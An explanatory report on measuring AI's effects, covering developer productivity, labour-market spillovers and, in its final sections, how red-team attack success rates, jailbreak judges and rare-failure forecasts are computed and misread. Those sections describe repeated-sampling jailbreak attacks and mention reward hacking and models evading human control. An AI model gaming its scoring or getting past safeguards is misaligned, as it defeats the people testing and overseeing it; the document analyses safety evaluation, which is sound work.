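The additional apps may be worse, or they may be as good as the earlier ones but people have limited attention for new apps. The study can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't count improvements to existing apps, which many professional developers spend their time on. The result is good evidence that a surge in new apps has not yet brought a surge in their use, but weak evidence about the total value of software.

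### A company that doubled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes the company has accepted) per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

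AI probably accounts for a good part of this, but not all. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing them with coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. At the usage levels of April 2026, the estimated gain was 46%. Other methods gave average gains after adoption of 14% to 42%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

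A one-month trial at this company might have found only the 12%. But He and colleagues are cautious about the later growth, because productive developers accumulate more AI use and better models came out during the same months. The gain was much larger in projects begun since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, statistically indistinguishable from zero), which fits the slowdown METR found among programmers working on mature code.

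Meanwhile, the load on each reviewer doubled, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, with the share that had a written comment from a human reviewer falling from 39% to 21% of all pull requests.

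The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat. This counts against a sudden drop in quality, since sloppier review would probably let more bad code through. It is weak evidence about problems that take years to show up, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

Even if pull requests had truly doubled, that would not mean the firm's output had doubled. A pull request is an intermediate good, like a car door. The firm's output is what customers get, and the data, which came from code repositories, AI tool logs and staff records, don't include sales. The count of pull requests also doesn't subtract costs. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

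The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting up their work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features roughly doubled. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, but this increase is harder to interpret. If AI writes a faulty feature and a developer uses AI to repair it, the company has two pull requests and one working feature. He et al. couldn't tell how often this happened. Counting pull requests may also miss gains, since lines changed per developer grew faster than the number of pull requests, and the count excludes design work and mentoring.

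This company was an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. He and colleagues suggest treating their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### When the bottleneck moves

An optimist can reply that none of these bottlenecks is permanent. Once coding is faster, firms have a strong reason to work on whatever now slows them down, and the company in the study did so within months. The tools are also taking on more of the steps. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, but autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits, because they produce pull requests themselves.

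The formula supports this reply, at least in part. In the earlier case, with σ = 0.25 and $\theta$ = 0.5, a second tool that raises reviewing capacity by half adds 16% to output in a firm without the coding tool. It adds 45% in a firm that already has the coding tool, because finished code is waiting there for review. Together the two tools raise output by 80%, although separate trials in firms with neither tool would have shown gains of 24% for the coding tool and 16% for the reviewing tool. When steps depend on each other, studying one tool at a time can badly understate the combined effect of several.

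Firms can also reorganise. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Mert Demirer advises managers to make teams smaller, move people to the late stages of a project, and use AI to speed up approvals. This advice doesn't come from a trial of reorganised firms, so it is unclear how much it would achieve.

An automated review may be faster but less effective. If the human check caught serious errors that the automated one misses, the firm has removed a safeguard and will find out only later. A firm can always clear a review queue by checking each item less carefully, and this will count as progress in output statistics. AI companies face this problem themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's expectation that human review will hold back AI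 development if staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. It also reports an analysis of leading open-source AI projects that found more code but fewer human review comments per line.

Relieving one bottleneck also exposes the next. Faster review gets more apps into the stores, where the limit may then be demand for new apps.

### Chains of tasks and average exposure

Many forecasts about jobs start from "exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. A common test is whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Researchers label each task and average the labels across the occupation. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Jagged Global Economy* that this average may wrongly imply that the effects of AI on different tasks simply add up.

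The order of tasks can matter as much as their number. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of necessary steps. If AI does a single step, a person has to check the result, but if it does several steps in a row, called a chain, the person checks only the last one. Chaining reduces checking, but if any step fails, the AI has to start the chain again.

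One of their examples has two easy steps and two hard ones. If the units are minutes, an easy step takes 8 minutes by hand. AI gets it right 70% of the time and each attempt takes 6 minutes to prompt and check, so the expected time with AI is 6/0.7, or about 8.6 minutes. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and far longer with AI. None of the steps is worth giving to AI on its own.

If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm doesn't use AI and the whole job takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both before anyone checks, and the chance that both succeed is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Their expected time is then 6/0.49, or 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand, so the whole job takes 24.2 minutes. Both versions have the same four steps and the same average exposure, but only the second gains from AI. A trial of one easy step in isolation would have shown a slight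 slowdown and missed the gain.

AI may even take over a step that people do better. In another of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time. Including that step still cuts the total time from 35.4 to 15.6, because stopping for a person to do it would break the chain. These savings depend on the assumption that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. Someone who receives a finished report may have to look into the data behind it, which would make long chains less attractive.

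Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. A more reliable model helps a firm little while the firm keeps its old arrangement, but the gain jumps once the model is reliable enough to make a longer chain worthwhile. A firm that benefited little from the last two models could therefore benefit a lot from the next.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues found signs of chaining in data on real work. They combined a US government list of tasks in each occupation with records of what people use Claude for. Tasks that people give to AI tend to follow one another more often than chance would produce. Among occupations with the same exposure, those whose exposed tasks are scattered use AI for fewer of those tasks. A language model supplied the order of the tasks, but the researchers found similar clustering in business processes whose order practitioners had written down. The data cover which tasks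 people use AI for but not how much time it saves them.

Despite their own warning, Murugan and colleagues built an index for 141 countries from average exposure, and it predicts fairly well where people use AI most. Job losses are harder to predict. Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure indices will overstate how many workers AI displaces when tasks depend on each other, because automating some tasks makes good work on the rest more valuable. Workers' income can even rise, as long as they still do some of the tasks that limit output.

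## What changes when everyone has the tool

A firm can clear all its bottlenecks and still gain little if its rivals do the same. Similarly, a jobseeker who uses AI to improve an application may take a job that somebody else would have got. A programmer who uses AI to write a useful program and then publishes it also saves time for people who have never used AI.

An ordinary trial makes a no-interference assumption, which means that a person's outcome depends on whether that person gets the treatment but not on who else gets it. This is reasonable for a headache pill, but much less so for a tool that people use to compete with each other or to make things that others use.

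### Direct, spillover and total effects

Suppose a share $p$ of the people in a market have the tool. Let $Y(1,p)$ be the average outcome of those who have it and $Y(0,p)$ the average outcome of those who don't. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1,p) - Y(0,p)$$
$$\text{spillover effect} = Y(0,p) - Y(0,0)$$
$$\text{total effect} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

A trial measures the direct effect, which is the difference between users and non-users in the same market. The spillover effect is how other people's use affects non-users. The sum of the two is the users' gain compared with a world in which nobody has the tool. The total effect is the difference between a market where everyone has the tool and one where nobody does. Without interference, outcomes do not depend on $p$, so the spillover effect is zero and the direct effect equals the total effect.

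With interference, the direct and total effects can differ greatly. Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for five jobs, and a tool makes applications more attractive to employers.

| Who has the tool | Users who get a job | Non-users who get a job | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 5 of 10 | 5 |
| Five applicants | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| All ten | 5 of 10 | – | 5 |

In a trial that gave the tool to five applicants, 80% of users and 20% of non-users would get a job, a direct effect of 60 percentage points. Anyone without the tool would benefit from getting it. But half of the 60 points comes from non-users doing worse than if nobody had the tool (20% instead of 50%). The total effect is zero, because 50% of applicants get a job whether everyone has the tool or nobody does. If the tool costs money, applicants as a group are worse off when everyone pays for it, even though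 none of them could safely give it up alone.

The loss is harder to see in a large market. If one applicant among ten thousand gets the tool, the effect on each of the others is far too small to measure, and a trial would accurately estimate that applicant's gain. But if the number of jobs is fixed, the others' losses still add up to exactly that gain. An unbiased trial can therefore still be no guide to what happens when everyone has the tool. To find that out, researchers have to compare markets where different shares of people use it.

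### Help for jobseekers in France

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) made that comparison for a French programme that offered intensive job-search help to unemployed graduates under 30. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly set the share of each area's eligible jobseekers who would get the offer at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and chose the individuals at random. The areas at 0% showed how jobseekers did when nobody around them had the extra help.

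The table gives the results eight months later for people who were out of work at the start. In the areas without the programme, about 37% of them had found a long-term job.

| Comparison | Difference in share with a long-term job | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, against others in the same areas | +2.5 points | 1.2 |
| Not offered help, against areas without the programme | −2.1 points | 1.3 |
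| Offered help, against areas without the programme | +0.3 points | 1.1 |

(The first two rows don't quite add up to the third because of rounding.) An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row, and its evaluators would have called the programme a success.

Fewer than half of these jobseekers took up the offer, so the gain among participants was larger. Crépon and his co-authors roughly estimated that a standard trial would have shown a gain of 57 long-term jobs per 1,000 participants. About 21 of those would appear only because the programme reduced the comparison group's chances of finding work, which leaves a real gain of 36. The same areas had about 2,300 eligible non-participants for every 1,000 participants, and 48 of them missed out on a long-term job because of the programme. The estimate is imprecise and the net effect could well be zero, but there is no good evidence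 that it was positive.

Displacement was worst in regions with high unemployment during the recession that began in 2008, where non-participants were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job. Elsewhere, the researchers found no significant displacement. This fits their model, in which firms in a slump have few vacancies and a faster searcher gets to one first. In a strong labour market, firms respond to better searchers by hiring more people.

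The evidence for displacement has gaps. If the number of jobs is fixed, non-participants should do worse as more of their neighbours get help, and Crépon and colleagues couldn't detect that pattern. But the eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share of graduates assigned help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young jobseekers assigned help by less than ten percentage points. The researchers also had no data on ineligible jobseekers, who may have lost jobs too. Earlier findings are mixed. A study of a British programme for unemployed young people found no significant effect on those left out, while a Danish study found hints of a large effect.

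### A tuition subsidy, with and without changes in wages

A national policy can also change prices and wages, which a trial with a few hundred people will not do. A partial-equilibrium estimate holds prices and wages fixed, while a general-equilibrium estimate lets them adjust. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, calculated both for a $500 increase in the subsidy for college tuition, using a model of the US economy in the mid-1980s. With wages fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, it rose by only 0.46%. In the model, having more graduates lowered their pay relative to everyone else's, which made college less worthwhile and offset most of the increase in attendance.

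These results come from simulations and depend on what people are assumed to foresee. If students assume that today's wages will last, enrolment at first rises almost as much as in the fixed-wage estimate.

Heckman and colleagues also simulated a $5,000 subsidy. People who never went to college earned about $9,500 more over their lifetimes because their kind of labour became scarcer, although higher taxes cancelled the gain. People who would have gone to college anyway earned about $7,700 less, even before the extra tax. Using the first group as a control for the second would mean comparing two groups that the policy had pushed in opposite directions.

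A trial of AI has the same limitation. If fifty translators in a trial work twice as fast, the going rate for a translation stays the same, and each of them could earn more by translating more. But the rate will probably fall if every translator works twice as fast.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

Researchers have studied AI help with job applications both for the jobseekers who get it and for the market as a whole. van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, ran a randomised trial with 480,948 people who joined an online freelance marketplace in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Half of them got automatic suggestions on spelling, grammar and style as they wrote the profile that serves as their CV. The suggestions raised their chance of finding work by 8% (confidence interval 3% to 13%). Employers gave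 the people they hired from each group almost the same average rating, 8.84 and 8.835 out of ten. So the better writing probably helped employers see what applicants could do, rather than tricking them into hiring worse workers.

van Inwegen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra hires came at other people's expense. They expect that effect to be small, because newcomers compete with a large number of established freelancers. That is a good reason to think that each rival lost little, and that the 8% is a fair estimate of the direct effect. But if the number of jobs was fixed, the rivals' losses still added up to the newcomers' gains, and most of them fell on people outside the trial.

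Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a similar marketplace, Freelancer.com, before and after anyone could have a chatbot write the whole application. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each application was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation above average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs that paid $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative only because not everyone finds it worth sending. After ChatGPT, employers put much less weight on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

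| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average minutes spent on an application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Share of jobs filled (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |
| Chance that an application succeeds (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |

The fall in the last row is almost entirely because there were more than twice as many applications for slightly fewer jobs (0.97 × 28.9/62.7 ≈ 0.45).

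Each application took 27% less time, as the second row shows, and a task-level study would report that as a productivity gain. But multiplying the time per application by the number of applications gives about 42 minutes of applicants' time per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after. Applicants as a group therefore spent about 60% more time competing for a job that was no more likely to be filled. This calculation is rough, because the timing data are missing for about 30% of applications and the later average covers only jobs posted from March 2024. AI was also not the only thing that changed between the two periods. For example, a larger share of applications came from newcomers in the later period.

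Galdin and Silbert's best-known figures come from a model they estimated on data from before ChatGPT. They used it to simulate the same market with written applications that carried no information. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability got jobs 19% less often, those in the bottom fifth got jobs 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers could compare little except price. Nobody has observed these changes in hiring, and the simulation deliberately leaves out AI's other effects, such as making the hired programmers faster.

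The trial and the simulation are compatible. The tool in the trial corrected text that people had written themselves, and it reached half of the newcomers over five weeks, so employers had no reason to start reading profiles differently. That changed once everyone could generate a tailored application, and no trial inside a single market would have captured how employers responded.

Workers can also respond by finding other ways to show their ability. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, compared developers at US public companies after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, according to how well AI handled their programming languages. Among developers whose languages it handled well, seniors increased their coding by about 9% more than juniors did. Junior developers instead moved towards more novel projects. Ye's explanation is that ordinary code had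 stopped being good evidence of talent. This is an interpretation of observational data, but it gives a reason to think that the simulated losses are too pessimistic for the long run, because they assume that no new signal emerges.

### Scientists' output and the range of science

Hao, Xu and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) that AI has put individual scientists' interests in conflict with those of science. The version accepted by *Nature* covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify the papers that used AI, which was mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI papers as a group covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

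The figures for individuals don't come from an experiment. Scientists who take up AI may be more ambitious or better funded, although the gap remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. The citation gain would also be hard for everyone to achieve. If all scientists used AI and published three times as many papers, they could each get 4.84 times as many citations only if the average paper cited about 1.6 times as much earlier work. Unless reference lists grow that much, part of the gain must be an advantage over other scientists, which would disappear if everyone used AI.

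The 4.63% comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so reading it as a contraction of all science is a jump between levels. Hao and colleagues represented each paper's content as a point in a 768-dimensional space and measured how widely batches of each kind of paper spread out. AI papers made up 0.75% of the total over the whole period, and adding them to the rest cannot remove a topic. Science as a whole narrows only if researchers who take up AI abandon topics that nobody else then picks up. They found that AI work clusters where data are plentiful, which makes such narrowing plausible, but they haven't measured it.

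AI can also make new areas easier to study. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced structural data for proteins that had none. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development.

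Individual papers may become more original while papers as a group become more alike. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, depending on how the researchers use it. A hundred papers could each combine ideas in a new way and still all draw on the same few datasets. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and work, describes a similar trade-off in several fields, where AI improves individuals' creative work but makes the combined output less diverse.

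### Spillovers that raise the total

Spillovers can also be positive, in which case a trial understates the total effect. Suppose half the staff of an office get an AI tool that raises their output from 100 to 130. They share the templates and scripts they make with it, which raises their colleagues' output from 100 to 110. Comparing the two groups gives a gain of 18%, although the users gained 30% and the control group gained 10%. Assigning whole offices or firms to AI would avoid this error but would still miss firms' effects on each other.

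Knowledge often spreads much further than one office. When a company publishes its software for anyone to use, people outside the company benefit, including competitors, but a study of the company's own developers doesn't include them. A scientific result also benefits everyone who builds on it.

Lower prices can also raise the total, as when cheaper reports attract people who had never bought one. A trial with a fixed list of tasks leaves out new products. These are hard to forecast by any method, and del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors know of no academic work that systematically predicts which new occupations AI will create.

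Most markets have both kinds of spillover. When many new apps are released, they compete for the same users' attention, but one of them may be something people badly wanted. In computer security, attackers and defenders each respond to what the other side can do, so giving both a better tool could favour either.

### Why a speedup does not settle the effect on jobs

Because these effects pull in opposite directions, even a perfectly measured speedup doesn't determine whether employment rises or falls. Suppose AI halves the hours needed to produce a report, labour is the only cost, and competition halves the price. What happens to jobs then depends on how many more reports people buy. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If a worker becomes $g$ times as productive, total hours of work change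 by a factor of

$$g^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

With $g$ = 2 and a starting point of 100 reports that take 100 hours:

| ε | Reports sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

All three rows are consistent with the same trial, in which every writer took half as long. That speedup could eliminate 29% of the work or add 41% to it. A larger speedup would widen the gap between the first and third rows, making the effect on jobs less certain.

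Real employment data are mixed, which is consistent with this. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. In the employment studies they reviewed, demand on online platforms for substitutable work such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for AI-related work grew. American companies that adopted AI cut hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%, but in Denmark the effects were smaller than 1%. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, so it may not apply to the far more capable agents now in use.

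Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tried to separate the opposing effects. They used CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI, to work out which tasks each firm's AI systems could do. Firms asked for fewer of the skills their AI covered. When AI's average coverage of an occupation's tasks was one standard deviation higher, that occupation's share of the firm's jobs fell by about 14.5% over five years. But when coverage was concentrated in a few tasks, which left workers free to put more effort into the others, the share rose by about 7.5%. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people. With these effects combined, the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI slightly increased their share of total employment.

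Hampole and colleagues didn't randomly assign AI to firms, so they relied on differences in how many AI graduates each firm's usual recruiting universities produced. This is a reasonable substitute only if those differences affected firms solely through their use of AI. A larger limitation for estimating total employment is that the study measures employment shares, which always add up to 100%. Shares show which occupations and firms gained relative to others, not how many jobs there were. Some of the growth at firms with AI may have come at the expense of rivals without it. Food preparation and serving lost employment share even though AI could do few of its tasks, because restaurants and similar employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly than the firms that did.

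## From red-team results to the safety of a deployed system

The safety of an AI system can depend on one reply in a million, unlike the effect of AI on jobs, which is a total over millions of ordinary tasks. Researchers often compare attack success rates from red-team tests to argue that one system is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. These are claims about a deployed system and everyone who will use it, but the tests usually cover a few hundred or a few thousand requests, often sent to the model without the rest of the system.

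### What an attack success rate counts

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate is usually the share of attack goals, such as getting help with a particular crime, that the testers achieved under their own rules, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. Testers who allow more tries per goal will therefore get a higher rate from the same system.

In one published comparison, a new attack method achieved 89% of its goals and an older one 31%. But the testers collected 392 replies per goal for the new method and picked the most promising, and collected only one reply per goal for the older one. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

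Converting a one-try success rate into a many-try rate requires knowing how success varies between requests. Suppose the one-try rate is 1%. If every request works on 1% of tries, 98% of requests will work at least once in 392 tries. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the rate over 392 tries is still 1%. Which rate matters depends on the threat. A customer who stumbles on a bad reply has probably asked once, but a determined attacker will keep trying unless the company notices and suspends the account.

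The choice of requests also affects the results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even without any attack, the models in that study complied with between 31% and 52% of them, but this rate counted some harmless answers as failures. One request was for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, and two clearly didn't. A test can also leave out requests that matter. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, note that most testing is in English, so a low rate may not show how a model behaves in other languages.

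### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Testers rarely read every reply themselves, so the judge is usually automated, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model. If a share α of replies is truly harmful, the rate they can expect to record is

$$h\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

where $h$ is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and $f$ is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, each of which produces harmful replies half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both. If it flags 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones from the first system, the recorded rate is 60%. If the figures for the second system are 76% and 16%, the recorded rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because its replies are harder to flag.

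Real judges differ by far more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A trained classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, and about 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. The ratio of a judge's recorded rate of harmful replies to the true rate is the share of harmful replies it catches divided by the share of its flags that are correct. On these replies, the classifier would therefore record a rate about 17% too high, while the worst chat model would record less than a tenth of the true rate.

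*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest recorded success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. The sample was hard because it left out plain refusals, which make up most replies and which judges usually classify correctly. But an attack success rate counts the flagged replies, so false alarms among them inflate it.

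Even the human labellers in that study marked a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, whether or not its instructions would work. That is a sensible way to test whether a model refuses, but it doesn't measure real harm, because useless instructions don't help an attacker. Testers who search hard for failures may also find some that are too rare to come up in ordinary use.

A single confirmed failure still disproves any claim that the system never fails in that way, and the developer can start fixing the problem without knowing how common it is. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and their objections to comparing rates mostly don't apply to it.

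### From a clean test to a million uses

If each use of a system fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A failure that occurs once in a million uses has a 0.1% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand tests, a 63% chance in a million uses and a 99.995% chance in ten million. Even a careful team running a thousand tests would therefore almost certainly miss a failure that users would almost certainly encounter over ten million uses.

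The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate $p$ when $n$ tests produce no failures. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05. This value is close to $3/n$.

| Tests, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

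These figures are limits, not estimates. A system that passes a thousand tests might fail 3,000 times in a million uses, or never, so the tests do not imply either outcome.

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but real failures often have a common cause. Suppose a chatbot's software updates each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking its safety filter, and one reply in a thousand is harmful while the filter is broken. The average failure rate is one in a million, as before. Over a million uses between two updates, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. The true chance is about 0.1%, but a broken filter would produce about a thousand failures, an outcome to which the formula gives almost no probability.

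Shared causes of failure also weaken the evidence from tests that find no failures. A thousand tests run on the same day all use the same version of the filter, so for failures with a shared cause they amount to roughly one test. The 0.3% limit would then be falsely reassuring about next month's version.

Users also change their behavior. Someone who finds a request that triggers a failure can repeat it and share it, after which the failure is no longer rare. The developer may then learn of the problem and fix it, so a failure rate measured before release can be too low for the first month and too high for the second. More tests drawn from the old mix of requests would reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting either error.

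### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer who expects billions of requests can't run billions of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from a small test. Instead of recording whether each request produced a bad reply, they estimated the probability that it would. A request that has never produced a bad reply might have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, or one in a hundred. If request $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad reply in $n$ requests is

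$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This version lets the risk differ between requests. The few most dangerous requests often account for most of the risk, so the researchers used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They converted each request's probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

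Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a bad reply, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. On the straight line, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, so the most dangerous of 10,000 would have a 1 in 100 chance and the most dangerous of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have produced no bad replies.

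Jones and colleagues tried this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests about each. For speed, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

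The deployments in these experiments were also simulated. They were at most a thousand times the size of the test and used the same kinds of request, and the simulated attackers didn't learn from their failures.

Forecasts were less accurate in a later test on requests from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used requests that the makers of a public collection of chatbot conversations had marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, the forecast from 250 requests for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

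They identify two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The line may curve, so that the worst cases get worse faster than the test suggests. Or real use may include a rare kind of request that the test lacks. If one request in a hundred million is of that kind, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. No line fitted to the test results can correct for requests missing from the test. The models were fairly small and the behaviour was mild, so the result is more a warning about the method than a measure of its error for today's leading systems.

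Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. They warn that a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

Another approach is to make rare failures common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweighting them to estimate how likely the original is to produce them. This needs far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail. The method estimates this probability for a given request, so a developer would still have to know which requests people will send.

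### Safety as a property of the whole system

Even perfect figures for a model would not settle whether the deployed system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a longtime software safety researcher, explains in a column for Communications of the ACM that a component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, while safety depends on what the whole system does in its surroundings. A gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre, but not equally safe. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

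Leveson concludes that engineers can't show that a system is safe by showing that each component is safe in isolation, which would be a fallacy of composition. They also can't infer that a system is unsafe from the failure of one component, because a component can break without endangering anyone.

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of attacks, and a separate test finds that the filter misses 5% of harmful replies. If the two kinds of failure are independent, harmful replies get through in 0.05% of attacks, or one in 2,000. But the attacks that succeed against the model may produce the kinds of replies that the filter misses, in which case the figure could be as high as 1%. The filter might also catch all of them. The separate tests are therefore consistent with any rate from 0% to 1%, and only testing the model and filter together can narrow that range.

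Leveson criticises engineers for assuming independence in this way. She reports that in virtually every accident she has studied, the system's risk assessment had found that such an accident could not or would not happen. This is good evidence that these assessments can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often they fail, because her cases exclude systems that never had an accident.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, apply a similar argument to the misuse of language models in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A fraudulent email may contain only a deadline reminder and a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model may never have been given. A model that refused to write any such email would be useless for ordinary office work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example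 in email scanners. They would use red teaming mainly for early warning of what attackers can now do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for a chatbot that sees one request at a time. An agent that can open the linked page, or that carries out a whole project for its user, has more of the missing context. They acknowledge that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, where a model earns a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so a model should always refuse to produce it.

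Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. Micro-level work looks for flaws in the model, while macro-level work covers the whole life of a system, from the decision to build it to its retirement. At the macro level, a red team might ask whether the problem needs AI, or how staff will behave once they rely on the system. The proposal draws on experience in cybersecurity, where testers have long examined buildings and people as well as software.

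### Dangerous abilities in the model itself

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli make a related distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) between downstream safety, which concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, and upstream safety, which concerns issues beyond any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control.

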